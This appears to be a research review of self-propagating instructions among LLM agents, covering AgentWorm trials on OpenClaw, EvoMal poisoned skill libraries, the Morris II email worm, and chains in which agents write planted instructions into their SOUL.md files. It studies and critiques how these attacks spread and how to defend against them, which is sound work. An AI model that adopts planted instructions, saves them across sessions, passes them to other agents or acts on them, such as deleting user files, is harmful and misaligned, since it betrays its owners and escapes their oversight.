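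Later researchers kept the random pairs and tried to change the rates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, let a few agents make a "cure" image that spreads through the same chats. They proved that the infection disappears if the cure converts infected agents more readily than the doctored image converts cured ones. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that the cure works by getting every agent to pick the same image, so conversations lose their variety. In their alternative, each agent simulates its own future chats and removes suspect images from its album. This cut the highest share of agents ever infected from over 95% to below 5.47%. Gu and colleagues had left open how to build a practical defence that meets their condition. These studies offer two for randomly paired agents, but neither shows what would happen if agents had regular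 partners.

### AgentWorm's trials

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested written instructions on an unmodified March 2026 version of OpenClaw. An agent that followed the instruction saved it in a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, carried out a task, and passed the instruction on. The instruction arrived through a web page, a direct message, or an add-on called a skill from a public marketplace. The researchers ran each combination of three routes, three tasks and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials.

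A trial succeeded only if the instruction was in the configuration file, the task ran after a restart, and the agent then included the instruction in its reply to an ordinary message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The rate was 82% for skills, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Agent passed the instruction on |
|---|---|---|---|
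| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because some agents passed the instruction on without completing the task.

No agent removed the instruction by itself. In all 90 further trials, it was still in the configuration file after five restarts. Any recovery would have to come from outside, such as an owner resetting the file.

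Zhang and colleagues also ran 90 chains of up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when the instruction spread by skill, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. Skills and web pages carry a fixed copy of the instruction, but a model sending a direct message has to write it out again, and the wording became vaguer and less authoritative along the chain. Chain lengths are right-censored at five hops, which affects the skill average most because many of those chains would probably have gone further.

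Success in single trials did not predict success along a chain very well. On Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model, direct messages succeeded in 96% of single trials but had a success rate of 74% per hop in chains. Web pages had a higher success rate in chains, at 86% per hop compared with 66% in single trials, which suggests that the two experiments counted success somewhat differently.

### From a success rate to an epidemic

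Zhang and colleagues project these results onto a population by multiplying each model's success rate by the number of contacts per cycle, d, which they assume to be 5. This gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant. Epidemiologists call the same product, contacts times the probability of transmission, the effective contact rate. *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) uses this rate to derive the chance that an infectious individual infects a given susceptible one, assuming that all contacts are equally likely.

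The product that Zhang and colleagues label R0 counts new infections per cycle, whereas a reproduction number counts them over the whole time an agent is infected. Wu and colleagues, in *Collective Loss of Control*, also write R0 as d times an adoption probability, but their d covers the whole infection. The two versions differ greatly when infections last many cycles.

For the long-run forecast, Zhang and colleagues use an SIS model of 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. They assume that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. Early on, one infected Kimi-K2.5 agent becomes three in a cycle, itself and two new ones, so the equivalent continuous growth rate is ln(1 + 2.00), or 1.10. If 5% recover per cycle, the continuous recovery rate is −ln(1 − 0.05), or 0.051. The infected share settles at

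1 − 0.051/1.10 ≈ 0.95

Even with the most resistant model, about 95% of agents are infected in the long run. The ratio of the two rates, about 21, is the reproduction number over a whole infection. For Minimax-M2.5, the ratio is 32 and the infected share is 97%.

Zhang and colleagues then raise recovery to 50% per cycle. This makes the recovery rate 0.69 and lowers the long-run share to 37% for Kimi-K2.5 and 58% for Minimax-M2.5. They conclude that preventing a large outbreak requires a change to the architecture, such as isolating agents in a sandbox, and that cleaning up more often is not enough.

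The 37% depends on the formula's assumption that an agent can catch the instruction and lose it within the same cycle. If new infections could clear only from the next cycle onwards, as in Gu and colleagues' round-by-round equation, the same inputs would give 75%.

The paper also gives two different speeds of spread for Minimax-M2.5. In one passage, the population is almost saturated after about five cycles, and in another it is near its long-run level after seven or eight. If the number of infected agents started at one and grew 5.2-fold each cycle, it would reach about 3,800 after five cycles, less than a tenth of the population, so only the slower estimate follows from the model.

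### How much depends on d

In this formula, infection persists if one infected agent leads to more than one after a cycle of spread and clean-up, or

(1 + d × success rate) × (1 − γ) > 1

For Kimi-K2.5 with 5% recovery, any d above about 0.13, or one contact every seven or eight cycles, is enough. With 50% recovery, d must be above 2.5. The table shows the formula's results for other values of d, with everything else unchanged from Zhang and colleagues.

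| Contacts per cycle, d | Kimi-K2.5, 5% recovery | Kimi-K2.5, 50% recovery | Minimax-M2.5, 5% recovery | Minimax-M2.5, 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 37% | 97% | 58% |
| 3 | 93% | 12% | 96% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| 1 | 85% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% |

With slow clean-up, d hardly matters. An agent that stays infected for 20 cycles on average has plenty of time to infect another agent, even if it contacts few peers. The 95% figure therefore depends more on the assumption that owners rarely intervene than on the assumption of five contacts. The conclusion about frequent clean-up, however, depends heavily on d. If agents contact two peers per cycle instead of five, cleaning up half of the infected agents each cycle ends the outbreak for Kimi-K2.5. With one contact per cycle, it also ends the outbreak for Minimax-M2.5.

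It is hard to say which row is realistic. The model's cycles of interaction have no length in hours or days, so five contacts per cycle is difficult to compare with observed behaviour. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which cover personal life as well as work, an agent received on average between 1.2 and 4.6 artifacts from other agents over a run of 10 to 20 time steps. Agents in a busy group chat would surely have more contact than that, but the model uses a single value of d for both settings.

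An outbreak that starts from a single agent can die out by chance even when R0 is above 1. Wu and colleagues accordingly say that R0 above 1 allows a non-zero probability of a large cascade, whereas Zhang and colleagues write that it guarantees an outbreak. Zhang and colleagues also apply the threshold of 1 to a per-cycle figure. By their own formula, an outbreak can sustain itself with about 0.05 new infections per cycle, not 1, when 5% of infected agents recover per cycle. With their main inputs, a chain from one Kimi-K2.5 agent dies out less than 1% of the time, assuming that each of five contacts has an independent 40% chance of infection and that recovery is 5% per cycle. At 50% recovery, it dies out about 31% of the time, and uneven transmission would raise that further.

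### Success in a trial and success in ordinary use

The success rates also have problems, some of which raise the projections while others lower them. In the trials, the infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, each lasting up to eight conversation turns. Multiplying the success rate by five assumes that the agent makes up to three such attempts on each of five peers in every cycle. If it made only one attempt on each, the figure for Kimi-K2.5 would drop from 2.00 to 1.10.

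On the other hand, a trial counted as successful only if the agent carried out the task, and an instruction can spread without that. Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on in 55% of trials. Using that rate would raise its figure to 2.75.

Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower than their tests suggest. In a real channel, the instruction competes with many other messages, and people may notice an odd request to change a configuration file. Owners change default settings, and some platforms shorten or filter messages. The researchers tested only changes to settings, one of which, sandbox isolation, cut the success rate to zero. They did not measure how much the other effects would lower the 40% or 84% rate.

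The rates also come from five particular models. Each projected curve assumes that all 40,000 agents run the same model, though the success rate for the most compliant model is more than double the rate for the most resistant. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the stronger Claude models generally behave as though someone had already warned them about self-propagating ideas. A population running on those models could have a much lower success rate than any in the table of trials, at least for the kinds of instruction that Papadopoulos and colleagues could generate.

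### Who meets whom

The projection also assumes uniform mixing, meaning that an agent is equally likely to meet any of the other 39,999. An agent that deals with the same five peers in every cycle can infect at most five, far fewer than the 21 that the formula implies for Kimi-K2.5 over a whole infection.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents and one of the channels that OpenClaw agents use, gives some idea of real contact patterns. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) recorded who replied to whom during the site's first three and a half days. On average, agents replied to 11.7 others and received replies from 11.7, but the medians were 1 and 6. Agents can read without answering, so replies give only a lower bound on exposure, but the typical agent had far fewer visible contacts than the average. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks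 in Moltbook* (2026) also found that a small subset of agents started an exceptionally large number of interactions.

Holtz found that nearly 95% of posts on Moltbook received at least one comment, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. *Form Without Function* (2026), which used later data, found that most contributions were still close to the original post, although the deepest thread had 48 levels. An instruction in a popular post could therefore reach many agents at once, while one passed on in a comment might get little attention. Multiplying an average number of contacts by a success rate ignores this difference.

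A model that assumes uniform mixing doesn't always exaggerate the danger. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated a game in which pairs of agents try to settle on the same word, using choice probabilities taken from four models. They then added agents that always promoted a rival word and measured how many it took to overturn the established one. On the most uneven network, the median was 3% of the population when these agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had few contacts. For most of the models, populations on networks were easier to overturn than fully mixed ones. But sparse networks could also make agreement much slower, and with four contacts per agent, one model took up to 12 times as long to settle on a word as it did with full mixing.

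A word convention spreads differently from a self-propagating instruction. An agent in Passaro and colleagues' game changes its choice after several interactions, whereas one message may be enough to infect an OpenClaw agent. The game's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many seeds an instruction needs. But they show that which agents are infected first can matter as much as how many, and a single value of d leaves this out.

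In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from a map of which agent's output enters which other agent's context. They tracked false claims through small teams of agents and counted an agent as having adopted a claim if its output stated or relied on it. In their model, a claim spreads at first if the transmission probability times the spectral radius of the map is higher than the recovery rate. The spectral radius depends on the actual links between agents and replaces an assumed average number of contacts.

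Xie and colleagues also estimated the probability of transmission per link for each kind of team. It was 0.67 in a team with a central hub, 0.92 in a layered team and 0.37 in a decentralised one. These estimates come from fitting a simplified model to the spread of false claims, not of instructions to pass something on. Even so, the differences suggest that a success rate measured in one arrangement of agents may not hold in another, so multiplying it by the number of contacts in the new arrangement could mislead. Fitted recovery was close to zero in several teams, which makes the ratio of transmission to recovery unstable. Xie and colleagues advise using the inequality in such cases instead of quoting the ratio. The reproduction numbers of 21 to 32 in AgentWorm's projection are unstable for the same reason, because they come from dividing by a small recovery rate that nobody has measured.

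Wu and colleagues decline to calculate R0 from their own hand-over tests. They treat R0 as a property of each deployment, which researchers can estimate only by recording how often agents make contact, how often they pass the behaviour on and how quickly they recover.

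## A branching process fitted to coding agents that reuse skills

Some coding agents save the tools they write as "skills". After fixing a bug, for example, an agent might save a short program for running tests, then read it before writing a new skill for a similar task. In August 2026, researchers used an attack called EvoMal to show that harmful code can spread this way. They modelled the spread as a Galton–Watson process, measured each factor of the reproduction number separately, and compared the prediction with what happened over five further rounds.

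### Copying through a shared library

The library started with 232 harmless skills and eight planted ones. For each task, a search tool picked the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task and showed the agent their code. The agent then wrote a new skill, ran it and stored it. It could not run the old skills directly, so harmful code could spread only if the agent wrote it into a new skill. Each planted skill combined a working tool, some harmful code, and innocent-looking structural elements that an agent tends to copy when it imitates the skill. Everything ran in a sandbox with fake credentials.

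A new skill counted as infected if it reproduced any of those structural elements. The researchers used 153 real software issues that involve the kind of tooling the planted skills offered. Across six models, agents stored an infected skill on 20% to 42% of these tasks. At least one planted skill appeared in the search results for 78% of tasks for every model, so the differences came from how often each model copied the planted elements when they appeared, which ranged from 26% for GPT-OSS to 53% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek's infection rate was 26% instead of 42%, so the main figures describe conditions that favour the attack.

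### What the model counts

The individuals in this branching process are skills, not agents. The infection passes from one task to the next only through the infected skills in the library. A generation is one round, in which the agent works through all 153 tasks. After each round, the researchers replace a random half of the library's non-planted skills with randomly chosen new ones. An infected skill's offspring are the infected skills that the agent writes from it and that enter the library.

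The expected number of offspring is

ρ = c × q × φ

where

- c is the copy rate, the probability that the agent reproduces an infected skill after the search has returned it;
- q is retrievability, the expected number of tasks per round for which the search returns that skill;
- φ is persistence, the share of newly written skills that get a place in the library.

In the terms used for agents, c is conversion, q is the number of encounters per round, and ρ is a reproduction number. The factor φ accounts for copies that never enter the library and so can't infect anything. For example, with 116 free places and 153 new skills, φ is 0.76.

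The researchers measured c in round 0, when the only infected skills in the library were the planted ones. To measure q, they took each infected skill that the agent wrote in round 0, added it alone to the original library, and counted the tasks for which the search would return it. They averaged φ over the rounds. For Gemma 4, the product is 0.317 × 18.5 × 0.758 = 4.44, so one infected skill should lead to more than four in the next round.

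The calculation assumes that c, q and φ are the same for every infected skill and in every round. It also assumes that the agent copies its own infected skills as readily as the planted ones, and that infected skills don't push each other out of the search results. The model assigns each new infected skill to a single parent, even if the agent had several infected skills in its context.

A separate test on DeepSeek casts doubt on whether the skills act independently. The agent wrote infected skills on 30 of the 153 tasks with one planted skill in the library, and on 64 with eight, about twice as many. If the skills were independent, eight would have caused eight times as many infections as one.

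The formula also counts only one round of copying, but an infected skill has a 50% chance of surviving each clear-out and spreading again. Counting later rounds would raise the predictions.

### Why five rounds may not be enough

The paper's theorem on finite-horizon dynamics applies the usual threshold at ρ = 1 to a limited number of rounds. If the library starts with Z₀ infected skills, the expected number after t rounds is Z₀ρᵗ, which is also an upper bound on the probability that any remain.

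The theorem also covers values of ρ close to 1. If |ln ρ|·T is at most ε, the expected number of infected skills stays within a factor of e^ε of its initial value over T rounds. The expected number therefore differs little at first between a slowly growing infection and a slowly shrinking one.

Suppose a library starts with 40 infected skills. After five rounds, the expected number is 31 if ρ is 0.95 and 51 if ρ is 1.05. Random variation between runs could easily hide that difference. If ρ is 0.95, extinction is certain in the long run, but the theorem's upper bound on the probability of survival doesn't drop below 100% until round 72.

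Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with small outbreaks. *Modeling spillover dynamics* points out that chance can produce what looks like a new wave even when R0 is below 1, and that many outbreaks with R0 above 1 stay small for a long time before they take off. According to *Modelling the Effects of Treatment Failure on the Minor Outbreak Duration*, a pathogen can also persist for a long time with only a few cases, usually when R0 is close to 1.

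### Taking the planted skills away

The researchers ran the rounds under two conditions. In the persistent condition, the eight planted skills were in the library every round, as they would be if an attacker kept republishing them. In the removed condition, they withdrew all eight skills after round 0.

While the planted skills remain, a new infection may come from one of them or from a skill the agent wrote. The infection rate could therefore stay high throughout the experiment even if the agent's own skills never infect anything. Once the planted skills are gone, each new infection must come from an earlier copy, so if the infection rate does not fall over enough rounds, the spread is sustaining itself.

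In the persistent condition, DeepSeek's infection rate rose to about 53% of tasks and levelled off. In the removed condition, it fell sharply at once and was 2% of its initial value by round 5. Removal made almost no difference for Qwen3, whose rate reached 67% with the planted skills in place and 68% without them.

The researchers also varied how much of the library they replaced each round. With DeepSeek, replacing a quarter kept the infection at its single-round level, replacing half brought it to the 53% plateau, and replacing three-quarters brought it to 60%, still rising at round 5. They describe this as a transition from decay to self-sustaining growth. But the result for replacing half matches the persistent condition, so the planted skills were apparently still present. If so, the comparison shows that faster turnover amplifies an ongoing attack, but not that the infection would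 continue without the attacker.

Public health officials usually can't remove the source of infection. A virus that pigs keep passing to people will keep causing human cases whether or not people infect each other. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues, 2013) instead estimates R from the share of cases that came from animals. If R is below 1, each chain starts with one infection from an animal and averages 1/(1 − R) cases in total, so R is 1 minus the share of cases that came from animals.

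For one new strain of swine flu, pigs had infected the first detected person in three of six clusters, which gives an R of about 0.5. For other strains, it was 17 of 21 clusters, which gives an R of about 0.2. With only six clusters, Cauchemez and colleagues could not rule out an R above 1 for the new strain under all their assumptions. Their method also requires data on where each case came from, which the removal experiment does not.

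Removing a source leaves behind whatever was copied from it, which is why removal works as a test but can fail as a remedy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this persistent descendant failure. In *SkillJack* (2026), agents turned poisoned records of past work into skills, and those skills triggered a policy violation on 40% of 25 test tasks. After the researchers deleted the records, the rate was still 32%. This shows that a derived skill can outlast its source. It doesn't show that the skill produces further skills, but EvoMal's later rounds do.

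Flawed skills can also spread without an attacker. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent accumulated its own skills, and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 50.0% as flawed skills shaped later ones. Deleting eight flawed skills recovered 1.7 percentage points, while deleting those eight and all their descendants recovered 6.7. These differences are small for a test with 50 tasks, where each task counts for two points, so they are only weak evidence of how much damage the descendants did.

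### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares the predicted ρ with the observed growth per round in the removed condition. Observed growth is the fifth root of the ratio of the infection rate in round 5 to the rate in round 0, so a value above 1 means the rate rose.

| Model | c | q | φ | Predicted ρ | Observed growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.145 | Nearly doubled |
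| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.035 | Rose slightly |
| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.983 | Roughly steady |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.871 | Halved |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.496 | Collapsed |
| DeepSeek | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.457 | Collapsed |

Every predicted ρ is above 1, so the model predicts growth in all six cases, but the infection rate rose in only two. Gemma 4's rise and Devstral's fall are small enough that five rounds are too few to tell which side of the threshold each LLM is on.

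The researchers say the predictions are roughly ten times too high, but in their figures the factor ranges from 1.5 for GPT-OSS to 12 for DeepSeek. They name DeepSeek and Devstral as the two models the predictions rank in the wrong order, but the predictions also reverse the order of GPT-OSS and MiniMax.

Some of the excess comes from how the researchers measured growth. The infection rate is a share of tasks, so it can't go above 100%. Qwen3 started at about 35%. Even if every task had produced an infected skill by round 5, its observed growth would have been only 1.24, so it could not have matched the ρ of 7.33. This ceiling doesn't explain why four of the infections failed to grow.

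For DeepSeek and MiniMax, the failure is in q. Over five rounds of 153 tasks, the search never returned an infected skill that either model had written. For the other four models, it returned infected skills between 287 and 741 times. Yet when the researchers added DeepSeek's infected skills to the original library one at a time, the search returned each for about 12 tasks on average. They dropped out of the results only in the full library, where other skills that the agent had written ranked above them.

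According to the researchers, DeepSeek writes tools for specific tasks, so its skills match the same few tasks and crowd each other out. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 write more general helpers, which keep coming up for unrelated work. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers have not tested which skills crowded out others.

The assumption about c was more accurate. Devstral copied its own infected skills and the planted ones at about the same rate, while Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS copied their own 1.34 to 1.44 times as often as the planted ones. More copying would increase the spread, so it can't explain why the predictions were too high.

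The experiment supports the formula's structure more than its forecasts. DeepSeek copied planted skills more readily than Gemma 4 did, but its infection died out because nothing retrieved the copies. But the researchers learned that q was zero only by watching the infection die out, and someone forecasting an outbreak would not have that information.

### Lowering the copy rate or retrieval

Checking skills only when outsiders submit them does not change c. The researchers prove that once a planted skill has reached the agent, a defence that checks only submitted skills and calls to them by name leaves the probability of copying unchanged. A blocklist naming every planted skill caught none of 275 infected skills that agents had written, because the agents had given them new names.

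The researchers' counter-prompt, a short note in the system prompt, lowers c by telling the agent that boilerplate in retrieved skills is not mandatory and that it should write only the code its task needs. In the main tests, on two benchmarks, it cut infection rates to 1.8% or less for all six models. By the formula, Qwen3's c would have to fall from 0.442 to below about 0.06 to bring ρ under 1, and with the counter-prompt it was at most about 0.017.

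The counter-prompt has to be specific. With DeepSeek, two general warnings to be careful left infection rates at 30% and 31%, compared with 42% without any warning. The counter-prompt also made agents copy fewer harmless helpers, but no model completed significantly fewer tasks. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew its exact text and had optimised the planted skills to get around it.

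A signed write-back gate works on q. It divides the library into an indexed level, which the search can reach, and a quarantine level, which it can't. A trusted curator signs everything in the indexed level, while new skills from agents go into quarantine. An agent can still write an infected skill, but no later task retrieves it. The extinction theorem says that the probability of retrieving such a skill is negligible, whatever the model and however the attacker designed the planted skill. It assumes that:

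- the search returns only entries that have a valid signature and appear in the curator's log, and nobody can forge a signature;
- the agent has no access to the signing key and can't induce the curator to sign its skills or add them to the log;
- skills that agents write stay in quarantine for the whole period;
- no other route, such as an error message or a memory summary, brings a quarantined skill into an agent's context.

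The theorem also assumes that a planted skill may already be in the indexed level, and it does not cover keeping such skills out. If an attacker's skill stays there, agents can keep copying it, but the copies don't spread further. The counter-prompt would also reduce this direct copying, since c applies to planted skills as well as their descendants.

A filter at the point of storage would act on φ instead. The researchers tried one that kept every infected skill out of the library. This stopped the spread but not the harm from each new infection, because the agent ran its new code before storing it. On 49 of 153 tasks, the harmful code had already contacted the researchers' test server by the time the filter acted.

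The gate's guarantee requires keeping skills in quarantine, where an agent can't learn from them. A curator might review them and release the good ones, but the theorem would then no longer hold, and the spread would depend on how many infected skills the curator released. Shang and colleagues tested this kind of review on their agent's flawed skills, using automated checks of format, content and effect on held-out tasks. After five rounds, the agent succeeded on 72% of tasks with 37 reviewed skills, compared with 50% with 179 unreviewed ones. Review can evidently preserve the benefit of learning from past work, but these checks looked for unhelpful or unsafe advice, and nobody has measured how many of EvoMal's infected skills would pass them.

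## Experiments that follow a chain hop by hop

On some models, EvoMal's infected skills stopped spreading because the search no longer returned them. An instruction that agents pass to each other in messages can also fail because each agent has to write it out again, and after ten agents it may have changed too much to work on the eleventh. To test this, researchers start a chain from one infected agent and measure the success rate at each hop.

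### Morris II and the mailboxes of Enron

The first version of Cohen and colleagues' Morris II paper, in March 2024, used the researchers' own emails. The January 2025 revision used public emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Each employee's mailbox had 50 sent and 50 received messages, plus one email containing the self-propagating instruction. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation. Before drafting a message, it searched the mailbox for similar emails and put the closest matches into the model's context. The instruction could spread only if the search returned the infected email and the model then copied the instruction into the draft.

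A trial succeeded if the search returned the email, the model copied the instruction word for word, and the draft disclosed at least one piece of private information from the other emails. With 20 emails in the context, about 20% of replies met all three conditions, as did about 20% of drafts that the assistant expanded for its user. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line, because the search returned the infected email less often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the instruction should reach a new assistant about once every five emails, which assumes that the recipients are still uninfected.

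Whether the search found the infected email depended heavily on details unrelated to the instruction. In a test where the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it included the infected email 77% of the time with one opening paragraph and 20% with another. When it returned 60%, the rate was 57% with one search model and 35% with another. The same text could therefore have quite different reproduction numbers in two companies that use different search software.

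To test repeated copying, the researchers arranged the 20 employees in 50 different random orders and passed the instruction from each employee to the next. They always placed the infected email in the context, so the test measures copying but not retrieval. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate stayed above 90% until hop 11, then fell to between 40% and 80% over the remaining hops, depending on how many other emails were in the context. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by hop 20, an average loss of only about 2% per hop.

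So these models copied the text very reliably once it was retrieved, and retrieval was the main obstacle. An assistant has at most about a 20% chance of passing the instruction on in a single email, but its chance of doing so at least once grows as it drafts more emails. In the version published at a 2025 security conference, Cohen and colleagues renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At 20% per email, that would take about 100 emails to different uninfected recipients.

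*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) qualifies the description of Morris II as a "zero-click" worm. The recipient doesn't have to open anything, but the application still has to index, retrieve and process the email automatically. The Enron tests show that the attack is feasible in assistants built this way, but they don't show that a worm has spread through public email systems.

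### Meetings between strangers

Morris II only had to get a model to copy some text within one session. In the chains built by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent had to adopt the instruction, save it to its files, lose all memory of the conversation, and then raise the subject with a stranger. One hop worked like this:

1. The researchers put the instruction in one agent's SOUL.md, the file that goes into its system prompt.
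2. They ran a fixed number of meetings in parallel, each between that agent and a different uninfected agent. Both agents had ten turns and were free to ignore each other.
3. A second model examined the files that the uninfected agent had changed. The agent counted as infected if these files reflected the instruction's content and would probably lead it to spread the instruction when it next woke up.
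4. The researchers discarded the uninfected agents and wiped the infected agents' context but kept their files. They then divided the next set of meetings evenly among the infected agents.

An experiment can fix the total number of meetings per hop and divide them equally among the infected agents. With ten meetings per hop, two infected agents would get five each, and five infected agents would get two each. Without a fixed total, the number of meetings in a successful chain would grow exponentially from hop to hop. The share of meetings that end in infection is an estimate of p, the probability that an infected agent infects a new agent in one meeting.

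The main tests used four instructions that asked for further spread and for an action, ranging from writing an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected instructions that did well in short trial chains, so the results describe successful instructions rather than typical ones. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The drop occurred mostly because agents merged the instruction with the default text in SOUL.md.

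The rates depended on where the infected agent kept the instruction:

| Infected agent | Target infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Target failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, instruction in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, instruction in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Among the later agents, 88% had the instruction in SOUL.md and 12% had it elsewhere. When it was elsewhere, the agent started with no mention of it in its system prompt and often overlooked or dismissed the note in its files.

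The rate of 17% is low mostly because agents that had saved the instruction didn't pass it on. Targets being harder to convince had little to do with it. When the infected agent did pass the instruction on, the target became infected in 62% of meetings with the first agent, 71% with later agents that had it in SOUL.md, and 55% with later agents that had it elsewhere. The first agent almost always passed it on, probably because its SOUL.md contained nothing else.

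### More than 1/p contacts

Papadopoulos and colleagues' rough rule is that an instruction will spread exponentially if each infected agent interacts with more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that an interaction infects the target. This is the usual threshold of R = 1, with R equal to the number of contacts times p. Because p also counts interactions in which the target never received the instruction, it reflects delivery as well as conversion.

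For agents with the instruction in SOUL.md, 1/p is about 1.8, so two contacts would be enough for growth. For agents with it in other files, 1/p is about 5.9, so they would need six. Averaging over both groups gives a p of about 0.50 and a threshold of two contacts, so growth would need at least three. Any busy agent will exceed these numbers if every contact counts, but several things can stop a contact from counting.

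The contacts in the rule have to be different agents that are still uninfected. In the experiment, every target was a stranger and each pair met once. If every agent instead had two regular partners and met each of them five times, an agent infected by one partner could infect only the other, so R couldn't exceed 1. Multiplying p = 0.5 by all ten meetings would wrongly give an R of 5.

The rule also assumes that an agent stays infected long enough to make those contacts. The chains do not test this, because an infected agent's five meetings ran in parallel from the same saved files. In ordinary use, an agent would go into its fifth meeting with files it had edited during the previous four, and it might have dropped the instruction or buried it under other notes.

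The threshold also rises as the instruction spreads, because fewer agents remain uninfected. With p = 0.5, it rises from two contacts at the start to four once half the population is infected.

Even above the threshold, a chain may die out by chance. With three new contacts per agent and p = 0.5, R is 1.5, but a chain that starts with one agent still dies out 24% of the time, assuming the meetings are independent.

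The experiment hides most of these early extinctions because it restores the full number of meetings at every hop. If p is only 0.17 and there are 20 meetings per hop, all 20 fail about 2% of the time, so the chain would usually last ten hops. In a population where each agent had two contacts, R would be 0.34 and the chain would nearly always die within a few hops. Reaching hop 10 in this design is therefore weak evidence that an instruction can sustain itself, and the infection rate at each hop is much more informative.

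The error bars on those rates are also too narrow for judging a whole chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues say in a footnote that they calculated them conditional on the state of the previous hop, and that the true variance at later hops is probably higher. If only two agents are infected after hop 3, they supply all the meetings at hop 4. The expected infection rate at hop 4 is then 55% if both have the instruction in SOUL.md, and 36% if one of them has it in another file. An error bar that takes those two agents as given leaves out the chance variation in which agents were infected, and repeating the experiment from the beginning could give quite different results. Running many separate chains would show this variation.

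The design also doesn't measure an offspring distribution, since each infected agent gets about the same number of meetings. It gives an average probability of transmission, but can't show whether a few well-connected agents would cause most of the infections. The gap between 55% and 17% does show that infected agents differ in how readily they transmit, even with equal opportunities.

### Drift: the text spreads while its content fades

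Another set of chains, up to ten hops long, carried ideologies instead of actions. The ideologies included concern for whales, AI welfare, the dominance of a particular country, and AI supremacy. An agent stayed in the chain if its files contained anything likely to spread further, even if the original idea was gone. To measure how much of the idea remained, the researchers let each infected agent look through its files and then asked it indirect questions. For AI welfare, for example, they asked for advice on shutting down some outdated agents and moving to a newer model. A second model scored the answers from 0 (no sign of the ideology) to 2 (a clear expression of it).

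Some instructions kept most of their ideology through the chain. With others, the ideology score fell hop by hop while the infection rate stayed about the same. In an AI welfare chain, early messages asked each agent to write down its position on AI rights, treat the next agent as having inherent worth and pass on the invitation. Late in the chain, the position on rights had disappeared and only the practice of taking the next agent seriously remained.

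Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two causes of this drift. Agents often rephrase messages, usually making them shorter and more acceptable to themselves. They are also reluctant to overwrite the default SOUL.md, which contains instructions to be helpful, so the ideology blends with those instructions. One chain began with a message about AI supremacy and ended with an agent that described itself as resourceful and direct and offered to write some monitoring scripts.

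Instructions to copy the text exactly drifted less. Gemini 3 Flash often complied with instructions to replace its whole SOUL.md with the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less readily, and the instructions that succeeded on it relied on additional files. Selecting instructions that did well over two hops was not enough to prevent drift, because many of them lost their ideology in longer chains.

The effect of drift depends on how researchers count infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counts an agent as infected only if it keeps both the instruction's goal and the directions for spreading it, so the number of infections falls when agents lose either one. In the ideology chains, mutated versions also counted as infections, which is partly why the infection rates could stay level. A value of p taken from such a chain would therefore overestimate the spread of the original ideology.

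The researchers also ran the four action instructions for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each. They deleted everything except SOUL.md between hops to follow changes in a single file. All four instructions reached hop 20. For two of them, changed versions appeared but soon died out, and most of the surviving copies were identical to the original. The other two accumulated changes, and one of these split into a group that stayed fairly close to the original wording and a group that shared almost none of it.

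Some of the changed versions then infected more agents than the original did in a one-hop test with 50 meetings each. Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as evidence that natural selection can make an instruction more infectious. That process is plausible, since only versions that spread reach the next hop. But with 50 meetings, the standard error on a rate of 50% is about seven percentage points, so if several versions are tested, the best may beat the original partly by luck.

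### A team of six coding agents

The chains consist of brief meetings between agents that have little else to do. The second experiment was closer to how people use agents today. Six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each, taking tasks from a queue, editing common files and sending each other private messages. One of the six had the self-propagating instruction in its system prompt and could only send messages.

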